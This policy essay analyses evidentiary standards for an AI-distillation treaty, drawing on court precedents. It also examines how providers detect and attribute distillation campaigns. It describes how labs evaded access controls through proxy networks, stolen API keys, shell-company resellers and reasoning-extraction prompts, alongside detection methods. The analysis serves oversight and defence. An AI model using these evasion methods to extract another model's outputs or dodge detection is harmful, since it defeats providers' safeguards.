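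If Chinese developers asked the industry ministry for guidance on the boundary, as one person told Reuters, the ministry knew that some of them thought they might be near it. The ministry did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Assessors applying a duty to prevent would want to see what the ministry told the developers.

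## Choosing how strong the proof must be

The American agencies' claim that distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness" might satisfy assessors who need only find a fact more probable than not, but it would fail under any much stricter standard. Negotiators could write the standard into the treaty. If they didn't, the assessors would have to choose one, probably by looking at what earlier international bodies had required.

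Those bodies have not settled on one standard. The Statute of the International Court of Justice does not name one. *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (Bills, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Lund University, found the Court inconsistent in stating its standard and not open about its reasons. The Court has asked for "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence of grave charges, but "sufficient" evidence in other disputes, such as those over boundaries.

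*Corfu Channel*, *Oil Platforms*, *Armed Activities* and *Bosnia v. Serbia* are the Court's judgments that bear most directly on an accusation of secret conduct. The World Trade Organization (WTO), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and a commission that ruled on claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia have used lighter standards. The table runs only roughly from the least demanding standard to the most, because none of these bodies expressed its standard as a number.

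| Wording | Body and case | What it had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Prima facie case" | WTO Appellate Body, *EC – Hormones* (1998) | Whether Europe had to answer a complaint about its ban on hormone-treated beef |
| "Reasonable grounds to believe" | OPCW Investigation and Identification Team, first report (2020) | Who carried out chemical attacks in Syria |
| "Clear and convincing" | Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, prisoner-of-war awards (2003) | Whether each state had mistreated the other's prisoners |
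| "Convincing" | International Court, *Armed Activities* (2005) | What Ugandan forces had done in Congo |
| "Conclusive" | International Court, *Oil Platforms* (2003) | Whether Iran had attacked American ships |
| "No room for reasonable doubt" | International Court, *Corfu Channel* (1949) | Whether Albania knew of mines in its waters |
| "Fully conclusive" | International Court, *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) | Whether Serbia was responsible for genocide |

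### The lighter standards

In a WTO dispute, the complaining state has to make a prima facie ("at first sight") case, which means presenting enough evidence to raise a presumption that its claim is true. The other state loses if it cannot rebut that presumption. A prima facie case is therefore more a rule about when the other side has to produce evidence than a level of certainty. According to *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022), the International Court of Justice sometimes applies a similar rule and treats evidence as conclusive if the opposing party doesn't rebut it.

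A distillation treaty would work in much the same way if it presumed that anyone who accessed a model under false identities had trained on its outputs. This presumption would be harsh if the accuser kept its logs secret, because the accused state would have to rebut evidence it could not examine.

The OPCW set up its Investigation and Identification Team in 2018 to identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. In its first report, in April 2020, the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. UN commissions of inquiry commonly use the same standard. It is met when a sensible person would believe the claim on the available evidence, even if another reasonable explanation remains possible. The team stressed that it was not a court and could not make a final finding that Syria had broken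 the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission ruled on the conduct of both states in their war of 1998 to 2000. It required "clear and convincing" evidence because some of the claims were so grave. American courts apply this intermediate standard in the more serious civil cases. The Commission refused to require stronger proof even where the alleged acts were crimes, because it was judging states, not convicting individuals. Of the bodies in the table, it probably had the task closest to that of a distillation treaty body, which would also judge states.

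### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946 four British warships sailed north through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. Forty-four sailors died and 42 were injured. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored German GY mines in the same channel. Britain sued Albania, and the International Court of Justice's judgment, *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), became the starting point for later arguments about how to prove secret conduct by states.

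The Court first connected the explosions to the minefield. Albania suggested that the ships might have hit stray floating mines, or that someone had laid the field after 22 October. The Court's naval experts ruled out floating mines based on the damage to the ships. Albania offered no evidence for the later date, and the Court called that theory "too improbable to be accepted".

Britain had suggested that Albania laid the mines itself, but it hardly argued the point, and Albania had no navy. It mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer, Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines loaded onto the two ships at the port of Sibenik. He said the ships left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. The Court sent experts to Sibenik to check. It concluded that even if Kovacic was telling the truth,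 he had not shown that the ships laid those mines off Albania, and it would not rely on what other people had told him. It also declined to infer collusion from Albania's treaty of alliance with Yugoslavia. The Court wrote that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required "a degree of certainty" that Britain had not reached.

Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court held that Albania's control of its waters neither proved this by itself nor shifted the burden of proof. But because an injured state often cannot get direct proof from inside territory that another state exclusively controls, the Court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Those inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt", so the standard of proof was no lower.

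The Court then relied on two groups of facts, the first of which was Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the strait closely since May 1946, when its coastal guns fired on two British cruisers. An officer who commanded the coastal defences just before the explosions testified that lookouts had orders to report every movement. After the British sweep in November, Albania complained to the United Nations about the British ships but not about the minefield in its own waters. Greece appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, while Albania opened no inquiry. The Court thought this made sense if Albania knew of the mines and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

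The other group of facts concerned what the lookouts could have seen. The experts estimated that laying the mines would have taken two to two and a half hours, and that the nearest mine was only 500 metres from shore. In January 1949 they tested visibility from St George's Monastery, one of the Albanian lookout posts, by having a blacked-out motor ship pass on a moonless night. They heard its motor at 1,800 metres, sighted it at 570 metres and could follow it out to about 1,900 metres.

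The Court concluded that no one could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. Albania had accepted that it would be responsible if it had known in time to warn shipping. Its lookouts had reported the approaching squadron almost two hours before the first explosion, but no one warned the ships. The Court held Albania responsible for the deaths and the damage without establishing who had laid the mines.

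### Whether training records are comparable

An accuser in a distillation case would want the same freedom to rely on inference that Britain had in the Corfu Channel case. A provider can record what a customer asked and what the model answered, but the laboratory trains its student model on its own computers, and only its own government can compel it to open its records. A foreign state would find it about as hard to prove what happened there as Britain did to prove what happened on the Albanian coast. Assessors could reasonably let the accuser argue from circumstances, such as the kind of requests the laboratory sent, how it phrased them, and how soon afterwards it released a model with new abilities.

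The comparison is much weaker when the accuser has to prove what the government knew. Albania's lookouts were soldiers, so the state knew what they saw. MiniMax's engineers know what data they used, but they work for a company, so their knowledge is not the Chinese government's. The Court could also show by experiment that any lookout would have noticed the minelayers. No similar test is possible for a training run, because it looks much the same from outside whether the data came from Claude or from the laboratory's own staff.

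The Court gave special weight to indirect evidence when the facts were "leading logically to a single conclusion". Requests alone would not have that weight, even as evidence of training, because a laboratory might ask Claude for a million pieces of reasoning to train on them or only to compare Claude with its own model.

The rule would also have to apply to accused states. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the logs in the United States, and China cannot enter their offices to check whether an account belonged to the person they name. If an accuser can argue from circumstances because the other side has exclusive control of the evidence, an accused state should be able to do the same about the logs. It might argue, for example, that the pattern of requests looks like that of a reseller serving thousands of unrelated customers.

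*Corfu Channel* also puts an obligation on the accused state, and this part transfers more easily to distillation cases. The Court said that a state asked for an explanation cannot simply reply that it does not know. Up to a point, it may have to say how it used its own means of inquiry. China would have to do more than call the accusations groundless, as its commerce ministry did in September 2026. It would have to say whether it had questioned the six companies and what they had replied. This duty is separate from the adverse inference that assessors might draw if a state refused to hand over a particular document.

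### The International Court's later cases

American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in October 1987 and April 1988. When Iran sued, the United States claimed self-defence, chiefly because a missile had hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* and a mine had damaged the warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. In its 2003 judgment (reproduced on WorldCourts), the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that Iran was behind these attacks. The United States was the defendant, but it bore the burden of proof because whoever asserts a fact has to prove it. A state that had to justify distillation sanctions to a treaty body could therefore bear the burden too.

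The evidence about the missile was poor. The United States had not recovered any fragments of it, and the Court found the satellite pictures of the alleged launch sites unclear. A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen the missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later. The United States also cited shipping publications that blamed Iran. The Court gave these no independent weight, because widespread reports may all come from one source and are then worth no more than that source. The same rule would apply to the State Department's April cable if it only repeated Anthropic's accusations.

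The evidence about the mine was better. Minesweepers had found moored mines in the same area with serial numbers matching those of other Iranian mines, including some aboard an Iranian vessel that American forces had boarded. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and noted that Iran and Iraq were both laying mines at the time. Assessors could meet a similar problem if a model allegedly distilled from Claude repeated one of Claude's unusual mistakes. The match would suggest distillation, but Claude's answers also circulate on the public web, where any developer might have collected them.

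Judge Rosalyn Higgins agreed that Iran's claim should fail, but in *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* (Higgins, 2003) she criticised the Court for telling the United States that its evidence was insufficient without saying what would have been enough. She asked, "by which criteria is sufficiency/insufficiency being tested?" She thought the mine evidence weighty "on any test", and noted that the Court had spent 15 paragraphs on the missile and one on the mines. Earlier judgments gave the parties little help, agreeing only that a graver charge needs more confidence in the evidence. She took no position on whether the Court's factual conclusions were right, but wanted it at least to state the standard for the case in front of it, as the Eritrea-Ethiopia Commission had done.

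Two years later, in *Armed Activities*, the Court explained more fully how it weighed evidence, though it still did not define "convincing". The Democratic Republic of the Congo had accused Uganda of invading it and plundering its resources. The Court said it would be cautious with material prepared specially for the case or drawn from a single source. It preferred records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and gave particular attention to statements that went against the interests of the speaker's own state. Under this approach, the Chinese papers that describe training on OpenAI's outputs would count for more than a dossier the accuser compiled for the hearing.

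The Court found ample credible evidence that Ugandan soldiers, including the most senior officers, had looted Congolese resources, but no credible evidence that Uganda's government had a policy of looting. Uganda was responsible anyway, because its army is a state organ. A state alleging distillation by a private laboratory could not rely on that rule, because the laboratory is not a state organ.

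In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, Bosnia proposed the balance of probabilities because the case concerned the breach of a treaty, not a criminal conviction. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The Court held that charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive", both to prove the acts of genocide and to attribute them to Serbia. It required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" for the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide.

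The Court thus adjusted the standard to the charge within a single case, and a distillation treaty that contained both a ban and a duty to prevent could do the same. But distillation does not seem to be a charge of exceptional gravity, given that the precedents are genocide and a minefield that killed 44 people. It is closer to the commercial disputes that the WTO hears. An accuser that called distillation a grave threat to national security would strengthen the case for holding it to a higher standard of proof.

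### A rule for setting the threshold

None of these phrases specifies how probable a violation has to be. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, can be used to set that probability based on how harmful mistakes would be. Bills traces its use in this area to a 1968 article by the American law professor John Kaplan.

Let p be the probability that the state committed the violation, F the harm of a false finding and M the harm of a missed violation. If the treaty body finds a violation, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected harm is (1 − p)F. If it declines to find one, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected harm is pM. It should find a violation when that does less expected harm:

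(1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M)

If a false finding and a missed one are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the usual standard in English and American civil cases. If a false finding is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%, and if nine times as bad, 90%. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is about 91%. According to Bills, commentators usually put the criminal standard at 90% or 95%, and some at 98%, which would make a wrongful conviction 49 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

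Governments would disagree about F and M. A false finding could drive away an innocent laboratory's foreign customers and discredit the treaty. A missed violation would leave the provider without a remedy and encourage others to distil. Suppose both states accept the assessors' estimate that a violation is 70% likely. If the United States regards the two mistakes as equally bad, it will expect a finding of violation, but if China regards a false finding as three times as bad as a missed violation, it will expect to be cleared. The states would do better to agree on the ratio of F to M when they draft the treaty, before either knows which will be the first accuser. Beijing has made its own complaint about American companies, so each state has reason to imagine itself as both accuser and accused.

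The rule assumes that a correct finding does no harm, but the accused state might retaliate against a correct one. If C is the harm from that retaliation, the threshold becomes F / (F + M − C). With F at 3, M at 1 and C at 0.5, the threshold rises from 75% to about 86%. A treaty body should probably ignore C, because otherwise a state could protect itself from findings by threatening to retaliate, as China's commerce ministry did when it promised "resolute countermeasures" against American action.

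A probability also does not show how much evidence lies behind it. Bills calls this the weight of evidence, an idea she takes from the economist John Maynard Keynes. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Assessors who had seen only the provider's logs might put the probability of a violation at 80%, and the laboratory's training records could then bring it down to 20%. If assessors had seen both and estimated 80%, further evidence would be much less likely to change their estimate. With only a probability threshold, an accuser could stop collecting evidence once the estimate passed 75%. The treaty should therefore also specify what evidence the assessors must try to get before they vote.

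### Why courts avoid numbers

Courts almost never announce such a threshold, partly because they want room to judge each case on its facts. Higgins thought that keeping this freedom had been the International Court's main aim. Judges on international courts also come from different legal traditions, and choosing a percentage would favor one tradition over another. Judges in England and the United States often speak of probability, whereas French judges ask whether the evidence has given them an *intime conviction*, a sincere personal belief.

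Numerical thresholds are also politically awkward. A body that announced a 75% threshold would be admitting a one in four chance of error when it found a violation at exactly that level, and the condemned government would repeatedly quote that figure. The International Court can hear a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, and Bills argues that it is especially careful where their sovereignty or reputation is at stake.

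Judges would also struggle to apply a percentage. Two judges who agreed that Kovacic's testimony was weak might still have put the probability of a Yugoslav minelaying operation at 20% and 45%, with no way to decide who was right. Some evidence of distillation comes with numbers, such as a test's false-positive rate, but that rate is not the probability that the accused state broke the treaty.

These are good reasons not to enforce a percentage, which Higgins did not ask for, but a body still needs to state a standard. Negotiators could write "clear and convincing evidence" into the treaty and record in an agreed commentary that they consider a false finding about three times as bad as a missed violation. Assessors would then have some idea of what the words mean without having to pretend they can tell 74% from 76%.

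### One standard, or one that rises with the consequence

A treaty body would make several decisions before it punished anyone. It might ask a government for information, send inspectors, make a formal finding and then authorise sanctions. Since a mistake does more harm at each successive step, the decision rule gives each step a different threshold. The ratios below are illustrative. F now stands for the harm of wrongly taking a step, and M for the harm of wrongly declining to take it.

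| Step | Main harm if the accusation is false | F compared with M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Officials spend a few days on a reply | One ninth | 10% |
| Inspection | Outsiders see a laboratory's code and data | One half | 33% |
| Formal finding | The state loses its reputation for keeping agreements | Three times | 75% |
| Sanctions | Companies lose markets and the dispute escalates | Nine times | 90% |

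The main argument for raising the standard of proof as a case proceeds is that stronger evidence also becomes available later. Inspectors may be the only people who can obtain a laboratory's training records, so a body that demanded conclusive proof before an inspection would be demanding evidence that only the inspection could provide. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets an even lower threshold. A state can demand an inspection on the territory of another state it suspects, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The International Court similarly acts on a preliminary view of the facts when it orders provisional measures, which are temporary instructions to protect the parties' rights while a case continues.

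The public may not notice how little the early steps prove. Bills notes that the press reported the Court's first order in South Africa's genocide case against Israel as a ruling on the genocide allegations, although the judges had taken only a preliminary view. A request for information about DeepSeek could similarly damage the company. A competitor's government could also make accusations in order to see a laboratory's work through an inspection. At a threshold of 33%, up to two thirds of the inspected laboratories could be innocent. The treaty would need to keep the accusing state's nationals off the inspection team and limit what inspectors could copy.

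A single standard would be easier to understand, and accusers would know from the start what they had to prove. It would also make sense because the penalty has no bearing on whether a laboratory trained on Claude's outputs. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Commission took a similar view when it declined to raise its standard for claims that involved crimes. The rising standard is oddest at the last two steps, the finding and the sanctions. If the assessors put the probability at 80%, the treaty body would declare that the state had broken its promise, then decline to authorise sanctions because it wasn't sure enough. The accused government would say that the body did not believe its own finding.

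This objection is strong against separate standards for findings and sanctions, but weak against a lower standard for inspections. An inspection is meant to discover what happened, so the body does not have to be sure beforehand. But it should declare that a state broke the treaty only if it is sure enough to act on that finding. The best arrangement is probably to require "reasonable grounds" for an inspection and "clear and convincing" evidence for a finding, and to choose sanctions according to how serious the violation was. If severe sanctions followed automatically from a finding, the harm they cause would have to be included in F, and a finding would need closer to 90% certainty.

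The treaty should also specify which step each kind of report can trigger. In its first report on Syria, the OPCW team claimed only "reasonable grounds" for its findings. Based on that report, the Executive Council demanded that Syria declare its remaining chemical weapons. Syria failed to comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its right to vote in the organisation, although no court had ruled on the attacks.

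## Examining the provider's logs

Whichever standard of proof a treaty adopted, the provider's logs would probably be the accuser's main evidence. When a customer sends Claude a request, Anthropic can record the account, the time, the IP address and, usually, the text of the request and the response. The accusations that OpenAI and Anthropic have published rest mainly on such records, but the companies have released very few of them.

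### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run distillation campaigns using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata (the data that accompanies a request's text), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors.

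Anthropic's grounds for attribution differed by company. Accounts linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns, and the metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of varied types, and the metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic caught this campaign in progress and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

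Assessors could check the roadmap, but several laboratories were building coding agents at the time, so a match in timing is weak evidence. The quick switch to the newest model is also ambiguous, since a reseller's customers would ask for that model too. The metadata seems to be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its threat report for September, described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories:

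| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges observed | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Collected Claude's written-out reasoning for its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Forwarded selected customers' requests to Claude and extracted its reasoning |
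| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Extracted reasoning, then had Claude clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | not given | not given | Bought other people's exchanges with Claude |
| MiniMax | not given | not given | Ran a proxy service through a shell company |

The totals cover periods too different to rank the laboratories. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, over half of Alibaba's average if Alibaba was active for the whole three months. DeepSeek's total is also about 80 times the number that Anthropic attributed to it in February, so by July DeepSeek might well have exceeded a numerical threshold that it would not have reached in February.

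OpenAI has disclosed less. According to FDD (2026), it made public its February memo to the House committee. In the memo, as quoted in a Reuters story carried by The News, OpenAI said it had "observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions. It added, "We also know that DeepSeek employees developed code" to collect outputs for distillation. Taipei Times describes the claim about accounts more cautiously, as something an internal review "suggests". Assessors would want to know the basis for the claim about code. A provider can often tell from the regularity of requests that a program sent them, but not who wrote the program. If OpenAI learned who wrote it from a former employee or from code published online, it should produce that evidence separately.

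### How many flagged accounts are innocent

Anthropic says that distillation traffic has three hallmarks: very high volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content of the kind most valuable for training. Its example is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete reasoning. Such a request looks ordinary until tens of thousands of variations arrive across hundreds of coordinated accounts. But a bank that has Claude analyse each branch's results every week might also send thousands of nearly identical prompts, so a detector that looks for these signs will sometimes flag innocent customers.

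Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are distilling. Its detector flags 95% of the distilling accounts (its sensitivity) and 1% of the innocent ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 950 distilling accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so only 8.7% of the 10,940 flagged accounts are distilling. The provider could still truthfully call the detector 99% accurate, because it classifies 99% of all accounts correctly.

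The result seems strange because a flag is quite strong evidence. A distilling account is 95 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent one, a ratio that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. But the odds before the flag were 999 to 1 against distillation, and dividing 999 by 95 leaves odds of about 10.5 to 1 against.

In October 2026 Anthropic claimed a much lower false-positive rate, less than 0.1%, for its safeguards against distillation, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The article also reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts. At exactly 0.1%, the detector in the example would flag 999 innocent accounts and 950 guilty ones, so about half the flags would be correct. Assessors would also need to know whether the rate applies to accounts or to requests. If it applied to requests and the errors were independent,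 an innocent customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

### Evidence from groups of accounts

Providers can do much better by judging accounts in groups. Suppose the provider sorts its million accounts into 25,000 groups of 40 that share payment methods or internet addresses, and the distilling accounts make up 25 of these groups. The detector flags about 38 accounts in each distilling group and, on average, 0.4 in each innocent one. If the provider pursues only groups with at least ten flags, it will catch practically all 25. An innocent group has less than one chance in a hundred billion of reaching ten flags by coincidence.

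That last figure assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, which they would not be in practice. A company that runs one program through 40 accounts sends similar prompts from all of them, so a detector that wrongly flags one as a distiller will probably flag most of them. If this happens to one innocent group in a thousand, the provider will pursue about 25 innocent groups along with the 25 guilty ones. Half of its suspicions will then be correct, which is still far better than 8.7%, and investigators can examine 50 groups by hand.

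*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tests a detector that examines the content of requests in batches of 1,500. The detector turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then takes a new batch and a batch of past innocent traffic, and compares the average similarity of requests within each batch with the average similarity between the two. The difference is close to zero if both batches contain the same mix of requests. The alarm threshold is set by comparing innocent batches with each other, so the method needs no examples of distillation.

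The test flagged 0.3% of innocent batches and every batch made up entirely of extraction requests. It flagged 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of the requests were extraction, but only 59% when the share was a twentieth. That last figure matters most for resellers, whose traffic mixes many customers' requests. The extraction requests came from published research methods and datasets, which may make them easier to recognise than requests from a laboratory that is trying to hide.

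The timing of requests offers evidence that does not depend on their content. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studies software that spreads one operator's requests over many accounts. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending another request. No more than eight accounts are busy at once, and the number stays much steadier than it would for 40 unrelated customers, because a copy that finishes on one account soon starts on another. If each copy is busy 80% of the time and picks accounts at random, the variance in the number of busy accounts is only about a fifth of what it would be for independent customers.

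Khilar used this to extend a list of known offenders. The method started with a fifth of a group's accounts and ranked all the others by how well their timing fitted. For several kinds of dispatching software, after 20 minutes of traffic, a randomly chosen member of the group ranked above a randomly chosen outsider 92% to 100% of the time. In another test, on a group that used random dispatch, the figure was 94%, but only 72% of the accounts the method would have picked out belonged to the group, because outsiders were so numerous that even a small error rate let many of them in.

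The groups that Khilar's timing test ranked almost perfectly included one built to imitate a legitimate company that spreads its work over ten accounts. Khilar concludes that timing shows "that accounts share machinery, not why". Khilar also proves that some ways of organising the traffic leave no trace in the timing, so a negative result does not clear anyone.

Khilar also describes a test in which the provider secretly picks requests at random and delivers the last part of those answers slightly late. If requests on another account then tend to arrive late too, the same program probably controls both accounts. Because the provider made the random choices itself, it can calculate exactly how often chance would produce such a pattern. Assessors could repeat the calculation from a record of the choices, but they could not check an analyst's "high confidence" in this way. However, cautious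 operators can make the effect harder to detect, and a positive result shows only that the accounts are under common control.

### From an account to a laboratory

An accuser has to trace a suspicious account to the reseller that runs it, then to the reseller's wider network, to the laboratory that used the network and, sometimes, to a named employee. Each inference relies on different evidence, and any of them can be wrong.

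**From account to reseller.** Investigators look for signs that an account does not belong to an ordinary customer. The September report describes an account created from a random email address shortly before use and operated through anonymising American infrastructure. Its logins came through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. The account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour writing a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. An investigator who assumed the account had a single user would have attributed all the other customers' requests to that researcher.

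Stolen credentials can lead assessors to blame an innocent company. According to Anthropic, proxy services use stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, the codes that a customer's software uses to identify itself. When a key is stolen, the log shows the name of the legitimate company that owns it, even though that company did not send the traffic. Assessors should treat the registered owner of an account as a lead, and ask the owner whether it recognises the traffic.

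Shared payment methods and coordinated timing can connect thousands of accounts. In February Anthropic described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so proof that the network existed is weak evidence of who sent any particular request.

Several laboratories can use the same network of accounts. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An accuser therefore has to divide a pool's traffic by customer before counting exchanges. A distinctive prompt can help. Anthropic says that Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request, so assessors could count and check the exchanges that contain it. But another customer might copy a prompt that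 circulates among developers, so the accuser would also need to show that the wording was private to Alibaba.

Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude is easier to check independently, if the forwarding is still happening. Assessors could write a few hundred unusual questions, send them to Moonshot's Kimi service, and only afterwards ask Anthropic to search its logs for them. A match would be hard for Moonshot to explain, since Anthropic could not have known the questions in advance. The assessors would have to send the questions directly to Moonshot, because an intermediary could have done the forwarding. Even a clear match would show only that Moonshot used Claude to answer its customers, which it could do without training on the answers.

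In the DeepSeek and Moonshot cases, Anthropic seems to have worked partly from individual staff to their employer. This is sensible when the metadata contains something only that person would have, but much weaker when the match is a name or email address, which anyone can type into a form. An employee might also use Claude for a private project, or for work the employer never approved. A developer of the open model Olmo 3 guesses in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's early use of Claude was the work of a small team that much of the organisation knew nothing about. The treaty body should not publish an employee's name unless the finding depends on it.

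A laboratory that buys conversations leaves no such trail. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges with Claude. SenseTime need not have had an account, and the people in Anthropic's logs were ordinary users asking ordinary questions, so studying their behaviour would not have revealed the sale. Evidence of the sale has to come from outside the logs, for example from the vendor or the laboratory.

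MiniMax's alleged shell company is a harder case. Anthropic says that the company hides its connection to MiniMax and resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but to no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the service to harvest its users' exchanges. But the service may sell only American models because customers in China can buy Chinese ones directly and don't need a reseller for them. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, but MiniMax had a commercial reason for that too, since Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies. Proof that the service saved its users' exchanges and passed them to MiniMax's training teams would settle the matter, but Anthropic's logs cannot provide it.

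### Why access does not prove training

A provider's records normally end when the answer leaves its servers. They can prove that the exchanges took place, and sometimes who was behind them, but the accuser usually has to infer that the outputs were used to train a model.

The content of the requests can make this inference strong. Someone who asks Claude millions of times to write out its reasoning inside fixed markers is evidently collecting data in a form that suits training. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu also sent captured reasoning back to Claude for cleaning, which would be pointless for someone who only wanted the answers. But collecting data for training doesn't prove that a laboratory trained on it. The laboratory might find that the data made its model worse, which, according to Interconnects, researchers have often seen happen with outputs from a particular teacher model.

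The September report makes a firmer claim about Alibaba than about Zhipu. It says that Alibaba's transcripts "were used to help train" Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but that Zhipu "likely" used the outputs throughout its training pipeline. Assessors should ask what evidence Anthropic had about Alibaba that it lacked about Zhipu.

A provider's logs cannot show training, with one main exception. If a laboratory used the provider's model as a programmer, the logs could contain the training code, file names and progress reports from a run. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its model-development infrastructure, and SenseTime used it to write the distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic has not published these exchanges. Such logs would be powerful evidence, particularly if the code named the file of Claude's outputs and the progress reports came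 from the same run. A script alone would prove less, because programmers write many scripts they never use.

The logs also do not show how much a laboratory gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News in February that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. He was more definite about access: "What we can say with confidence is they distilled us at scale." Anthropic has since said that, in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This shows that the gains were possible, but an accuser would need evidence from the student model or its training records to satisfy a clause that measures gains.

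Anthropic also said in February that it had no evidence of the Chinese government directly coordinating the campaigns. The September report's details about customers don't show whether the state ordered the distillation, though an accuser might cite them. One person whose requests Moonshot forwarded was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and some of the requests DeepSeek forwarded came from engineers working for a city police force. These customers believed they were using Chinese models, and another customer worked with data from a Russian defence agency.

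### What the exchange counts amount to

A count of exchanges is large or small only relative to something else. In February, Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens, about one fifty-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data listed in DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model.

Pretraining is the wrong comparison for most distillation, which mainly affects post-training. Interconnects reports that Olmo 3's developers used a post-training set of 20 billion tokens and would have considered ten times as much very reasonable. DeepSeek's 300 million tokens would be 1.5% of that set. The same assumption gives much larger shares for other campaigns:

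| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Compared with Olmo 3's post-training set | Compared with V3's pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 1.5% | 0.002% |
| DeepSeek, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 1.2 times | 0.16% |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 26 billion | 1.3 times | 0.18% |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 302 billion | 15 times | 2% |

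The assumption of 2,000 tokens per exchange may be too low. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax a combined total of 150 to 400 billion tokens in the February report. It considers that enough to improve post-training meaningfully, but considers DeepSeek's share negligible. Even at the higher rate, DeepSeek's early exchanges would total only 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens.

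But the counts may also overstate what a laboratory obtained. An AI agent typically resends the earlier conversation with every step, so a long session can appear as many exchanges that repeat the same text. Most of the roughly 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were for cleaning material that Zhipu had already collected. When one laboratory tested over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, Claude rejected the vast majority.

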